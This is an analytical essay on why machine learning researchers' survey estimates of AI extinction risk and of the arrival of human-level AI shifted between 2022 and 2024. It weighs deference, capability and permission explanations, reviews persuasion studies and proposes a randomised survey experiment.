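The rise in ESPAI's estimates between October 2023 and December 2024 may be partly due to who replied. If some of the rise has another cause, there are three main explanations. Researchers may have deferred to eminent colleagues, or they may have reacted to what new AI systems could do. Their beliefs may also have changed very little, while admitting to them became acceptable.

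Most machine learning researchers do not study catastrophic risk, and most of those in Severin Field's questionnaire had at most heard of instrumental convergence. They can sensibly give weight to the judgment of people who have worked through the arguments, as patients do with doctors. Hinton and Bengio were warning about a technology they had helped invent and spent their careers on, so a colleague who had put the risk at 2% might well conclude that she had missed something.

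According to the capability explanation, researchers can judge what AI can do without Hinton, because they use the systems and some of them build them. In 2023 most ESPAI respondents told Grace and colleagues that their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. For the median respondent, who had worked in the area for five years, the second half began around 2021. Anyone who had believed that neural networks could not reason, and then saw one do it, had reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

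Anonymous surveys support the permission explanation, that speaking became acceptable, because in 2022 they showed far more concern than researchers voiced in public. Researchers who expect ridicule keep quiet, and their silence helps convince their colleagues that nobody is worried. A famous person who speaks first can end this silence for many people at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented under *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase three years earlier to describe what it hoped its own statement would do.

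### What each explanation predicts

| | Deference | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates of catastrophe | Rise after the famous warnings | Rise after striking new systems | Stay about the same |
| Public statements | Come after eminent people speak, and cite them | Come after new systems or incidents, and cite those | Multiply once speaking is safe, including from people who have worried for years |
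| Dates for HLMI | Move towards the dates eminent people give | Move earlier | Stay about the same |
| Who changes most | Junior researchers and those who have thought little about the subject | People who work closest to the newest systems | People with most to lose by speaking, and only in public |

Either cause could explain the earlier dates for HLMI, because researchers would have shortened their forecasts whether they were listening to Hinton and Bengio or trying out GPT-4. Hinton and Bengio both estimated in 2023 that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. Over the same months, the year by which ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, which was closer to that range but still outside it.

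The link from earlier dates to greater fear is also weaker than it looks. For a disaster that HLMI causes within some period, the arithmetic is:

chance of disaster = chance that HLMI arrives in time × chance of disaster if it arrives

ESPAI's value question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers should reflect only the chance of disaster if it does. A researcher who moves her HLMI forecast 13 years earlier has no arithmetical reason to change her answer. The 100-year version of the extinction question also depends on the chance that HLMI arrives in that time, but the effect is small. Suppose she thinks HLMI would carry a 10% chance of disaster, and new systems raise her estimate of the chance that it arrives within the century from 80% to 85%. Her answer should rise from 8% to 8.5%, and if she rounds to the nearest 10%, it will be 10% both times.

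The capability explanation therefore works only if researchers also believed that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. Bengio, who thought nobody yet knew how to control such systems, believed this, but LeCun did not. Most ESPAI respondents may have been closer to LeCun's view. Their expectations of what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

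### From 2022 to 2023

Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive changed substantially in this interval, but their median estimates of extinction risk did not. This is hard to reconcile with the view that either the warnings of 2023 or ChatGPT made researchers more afraid of catastrophe.

How strongly the survey results count against these explanations depends on the question. From 2022 to 2023, the mean answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general version of the extinction question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control version. But only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22.1 points. The standard error of the change in the mean is therefore about 1.9 points, and the data fit anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four. Concern could have risen as much in 2023 as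 it apparently did in 2024 without a clear change in the answers to the extinction question. The value question had far more answers, and its mean clearly fell, which gives no sign of growing concern unless the new order of the questions in 2023 hid it.

The spread of answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. On the general version, the standard deviation was 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, and the interquartile range was 19 points in both years. If some researchers had deferred to Hinton and others to LeCun, the average might have stayed the same, but the answers would have spread out.

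The forecast dates give a little support to deference as an explanation, because respondents moved their forecasts for HLMI forward by much more than those for specific tasks. Researchers who had absorbed a general message that human-level AI was near would mainly revise the general forecast, while those who had drawn their own conclusions from GPT-4 might also have revised their forecasts for particular skills. However, the task forecasts had little room to move earlier, which weakens this evidence.

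The risk estimates from this period are best explained by senior researchers' endorsement making it easier for others to voice concerns they already had. Public statements multiplied while anonymous answers did not become gloomier, as one would expect if the people who signed the letters had already been worried. This explanation can't account for the expected date of HLMI moving from 2060 to 2047, though, because nobody had risked ridicule by expecting it in 2047 instead of 2060. It is also doubtful for the two most famous cases, since Hinton and Bengio both said they had changed their minds.

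### From 2023 to 2024

Researchers' forecast dates and risk estimates moved together in the later interval. Either deference to senior researchers or more capable AI could be the cause, since there were new developments of both kinds. Tech Brew noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived after the London survey of researchers had closed in July 2024. OpenAI had released one by September. Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October, and AI Impacts opened its next survey in December.

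The idea that senior endorsement gave researchers permission to voice their concern fits less well here, because it doesn't explain why concern would rise in anonymous answers. It could still hold if researchers had been reluctant to admit the fear even to themselves, but that is hard to distinguish from a change of belief.

Timing cannot show whether warnings or new systems raised concern, because each interval contains both. The letters of 2023 came within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton's prize came within weeks of the reasoning models. One could score each interval for the strength of its warnings and of its new systems, and assume that each unit of either adds a fixed amount to the mean estimate of extinction risk. That mean rose by 0.5 points in the earlier interval and 2.1 in the later one, which gives two equations with two unknowns, the amount added per unit of warnings and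 the amount added per unit of new systems.

| Scores for the earlier and later intervals | Effect of one unit of warnings | Effect of one unit of new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings 2 and 1, new systems 1 and 2 | −0.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Warnings 1 and 2, new systems 2 and 1 | +1.2 points | −0.4 points |

Swapping the scores reverses the conclusion. The scores in the upper row fit the view that two widely signed letters mattered more than one prize, and that reasoning models impressed specialists more than chatbots had. The scores in the lower row fit the view that ChatGPT was the great surprise, and that warnings take a year or more to sink in, so the 2023 letters had most of their effect in 2024. Both views are reasonable, and two surveys are not enough to decide between them.

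### Endorsement as a step in the chain

Senior endorsement and more capable AI may also both be causes, with more capable AI acting partly through endorsement. The chain of events probably ran like this. Engineers built a much better model. An eminent researcher tried it and concluded that machines would surpass people sooner than he had thought. He connected this with an older argument about why such machines could be dangerous, and he said so in public. A colleague read his warning and raised her own estimate of the danger. In that chain, the warning is a mediator, a step through which the new model affected her. If she tried the model herself, it may have affected her directly as well.

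Suppose the new models raised researchers' mean estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by two points, half a point because researchers tried them and one and a half because famous colleagues tried them and warned of the danger. The estimate would not have risen without the models, so capability caused all of the rise. Endorsement caused three quarters of it, since the estimate would have risen only half a point without the famous colleagues. These shares add up to 175% because the one and a half points count toward both causes.

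Bengio's own account fits this chain, because he said he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier. So does Stephanie Chan's comment under the July 2026 letter. She was surprised at how fast the technology was advancing, and said this was why many prominent leaders had supported the ability to slow down. Her comment therefore involves both capability and endorsement. Other comments on the page are easier to classify. Dawn Song, for example, pointed to capability, citing tests from her own evaluation work in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

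Warnings may also have no effect until AI systems are capable enough. Stuart Russell warned the public in 2014, and Bengio read Russell's book in draft around 2019 without changing his research. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome in ESPAI was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. If a warning works only on people who have just seen something startling, its effect can't be separated from the effect of what they saw.

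Influence can also run from junior researchers to senior ones. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that one in ten was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who is far less famous, had put the figure at more than 10% at about the same time. The similarity may be a coincidence, or a question from the interviewer may explain it.

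### Which researchers were already worried

Comparing researchers with each other is another way to test the explanations. If nearer dates cause fear, people who expect HLMI sooner should be more afraid. In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was twice that of people who had studied in Europe or North America.

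The change over time counts against reading this as support for the capability explanation. If an 11-year difference were enough to double the median, the 13-year shift across the whole field between 2022 and 2023 should have at least doubled it too, but the median did not change. Something else about where people studied probably explains most of the regional gap.

A better test would check whether individuals who expected HLMI sooner also gave higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Anyone could run it, because AI Impacts offers the 2023 survey with open-source code for reanalysing it, and nearly all of the 1,714 respondents who gave dates for HLMI must also have answered a question about catastrophe. Even a strong correlation would not show which belief caused the other, since people who fear AI may be more inclined to believe that it is close.

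Interviews from before ChatGPT suggest some connection between expecting more capable AI and worrying about it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asking whether they seemed valid. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that thinking artificial general intelligence will happen at all is roughly a precondition for worrying about it, and that people who expected it sooner were more interested in working on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend.

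If deference to senior researchers explains the rise in concern, junior researchers' concern should have risen more than that of their seniors. ESPAI's early-career respondents do seem to be more worried, but Gates cites, but did not check, an analysis of the 2022 survey that found the same pattern before Hinton or Bengio had spoken out. It would help to know how much the gap widened afterwards, which the published results do not show for the extinction question.

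In Gates's interviews, researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower h-index on average, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written, and were perhaps a couple of years younger. People at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, with a correlation of 0.37 among the 67 who could be compared. So in early 2022 more eminent researchers already seem to have been more receptive, at least in private conversation. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the apparent ones will be due to chance. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, citation counts made almost no difference to concern.

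Portfolio reports that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much less AI progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts may be discounting the views of people with something to sell, but they are clearly not deferring to the industry's most prominent figures on the timing of AI.

### Attempts to change researchers' minds

All three explanations assume something about what persuades researchers, and a few small studies have looked at that directly. Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the participants. Of the 82 who answered, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work.

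This happened before ChatGPT, and Gates is not an AI researcher. Argument alone can apparently change researchers' beliefs, without a startling new system or a famous researcher's endorsement. That would help explain why support for safety research rose so much before 2022. But there was no comparison group, and the question did not ask which way people's beliefs had changed. What people said in the interview also predicted their actions poorly, since none of those who later took some new action had said at the time that they would be interested in alignment research.

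Gates found that neither a researcher's timeline for artificial general intelligence nor their sympathy with the arguments predicted a lasting effect. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates had suggested that older people with established careers resist new ideas more and need a longer conversation. Hinton, at 75, is an exception.

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns then showed a set of readings about AI safety and one recorded talk to 28 people, chosen at random from the 2021 authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Writing by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Gates's own talk and an article by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next, followed by pieces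 by Schulman and Russell. Participants tended to dislike the essays of Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a foundation, and Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher. Several said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophy and an emphasis on fear.

This is some evidence for deference, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers write more technical texts than philosophers do, so participants may have been responding to the style or to the name. Russell, one of the most eminent people in AI, did worse than Gates, which would be odd if only names mattered. On the other hand, the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. One reader proposed a follow-up using the same articles with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed to matter, but said the team probably lacked the money and the access to researchers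 to test it.

Another reader pointed out that people can like a text without changing their minds. Steinhardt's winning series barely mentions existential risk, so readers had less to accept than they did with Carlsmith's essay. An article unrelated to the danger would also have scored well in the study if readers liked it.

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 did measure changes of mind. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes before a discussion with a sceptical interviewer and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

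| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as the deference explanation predicts, since they had the least knowledge to weigh against the speaker's authority. But they also had the most to learn from the speaker's arguments, so the pattern is equally consistent with people being persuaded by those arguments. None of the ten experts moved up, but this is weak evidence that experts were harder to move. If they had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been about a one in twelve chance that none of them did. Most of the audience were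 not researchers, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who wrote up the results. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the talk might have changed how much they thought they had known.

The Harvard audience's views shifted by six points after an hour in a lecture hall, but ESPAI shows no measurable shift among researchers after a year of letters, television interviews and headlines. Perhaps researchers are harder to persuade than people who go to book events. It may also be that few of them spent an hour on the arguments in 2023, and that seeing a famous name on a letter is much less persuasive.

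None of these studies isolates the effect of endorsement. Field's experiment came closest because he randomly assigned researchers passages by Russell and others, but the passages differed in argument as well as author. Experiments on expert endorsement have mostly used members of the public, who have more reason to defer than machine learning researchers because they cannot judge a technical argument themselves.

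### News coverage as a further cause

Most researchers learned of the letters and of Hinton's resignation from journalists. Heavy news coverage can make a danger come to mind more easily, regardless of who is warning or what the systems can do. It would also give worried researchers the impression that others shared their concern, which could make them feel freer to voice it.

ESPAI's estimates were flat or lower in 2023, when extinction was on front pages, and slightly higher during the quieter period that followed, which the Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr described. If coverage were the main cause, concern should have risen in 2023 and then eased. Coverage could still be the main cause if its effect took a long time to appear, but allowing a delay of any length would make the explanation fit any result.

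A survey in the autumn of 2026 would not take place in such a quiet period. Portfolio wrote in October, admitting slight exaggeration, that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about AI. There had also been new systems and alarming security incidents in the months before. If estimates have risen since 2024, the rise will be consistent with every explanation in this section.

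### An experiment that could separate the causes

Two surveys may already contain some evidence, because relevant events happened while they were open. CBS broadcast its interview with Hinton during AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If the released data include the date of each reply, anyone could compare the answers from before and after the broadcast. The comparison would be rough, because people who reply to the first email differ from those who need four reminders, and many respondents will not have seen the programme. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel may allow a similar comparison for AI capability. Its eighth round launched on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added a much more capable model to its results. Presumably some panel members had answered by then and others had not.

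A proper test would be a randomised experiment. Researchers who had published in ESPAI's six venues would estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, say when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and report how much they had thought about the subject. A few weeks later, the organisers would randomly assign the same people to read different messages and then ask them the questions again.

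Half the participants would read the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement with Hinton's and Bengio's names beneath it, and half would read it without names. That would isolate the effect of the endorsement, because the argument would be identical. Both men signed the statement, so the design would also avoid the deception of putting a famous name on somebody else's article. The organisers could add a version with the names of obscure signers to see whether it matters who endorses the statement or only that somebody does. A further group could read a short statement by LeCun. If his name lowered estimates as much as Hinton's raised them, that would be strong evidence of deference.

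Half of the people in each group would also be randomly assigned to read an independently checked account of what the newest systems can do, and the other half an account of systems from a few years earlier. Every respondent would then contribute to both comparisons. The organisers could also see whether the famous names had more effect on people who had just read about the newest systems, and whether they had any effect on the others.

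Permission concerns what people will say in public, so it needs its own measure. After giving an anonymous estimate, each respondent could choose whether to let the organisers publish their name under the statement. A random half would first be told that 51% of researchers in the last ESPAI survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If this made people more willing to sign without changing their estimates, fear of being alone in their view had been keeping them quiet. One hint that this might happen comes from 2023, when only 10% of the respondents asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although the forecasts ranged over many decades.

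The organisers would ask everyone again after six months, because an effect that fades within weeks could not explain a change between surveys 14 months apart. A Delphi study could answer part of the question more cheaply. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the anonymity of such a study limits the pressure to conform. Showing a random half of the participants the others' names would show how much the names add to that pressure.

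Even a careful experiment would understate the effect of the warnings, because nearly every researcher has known since 2023 that Hinton is worried. Those who defer to him have probably already changed their views, so a reminder would move them less than the original news did. The panel would help, because its members would still be answering surveys when another eminent person changed their mind or a new system surprised researchers.

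It would also need to be large. The number of people required in each of two groups, for a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of *d* points, is about:

2 × (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers. Single answers to the general extinction question have a standard deviation of 23 points. If a person's two answers correlate at 0.7, which is a guess, *s* is about 17.8. To detect an effect of two points, roughly the size of the rise in 2024, the organisers would need about 1,240 people in each group, or nearly 2,500 who answer twice. Without the earlier answers, they would need more than 4,000. Field had about 22 people for each passage, which on the same assumptions is enough to detect a difference of about 15 points. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023, so nine in ten would have had to answer again to reach 2,500. The 1,580 it analysed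 in 2024 would have been too few.
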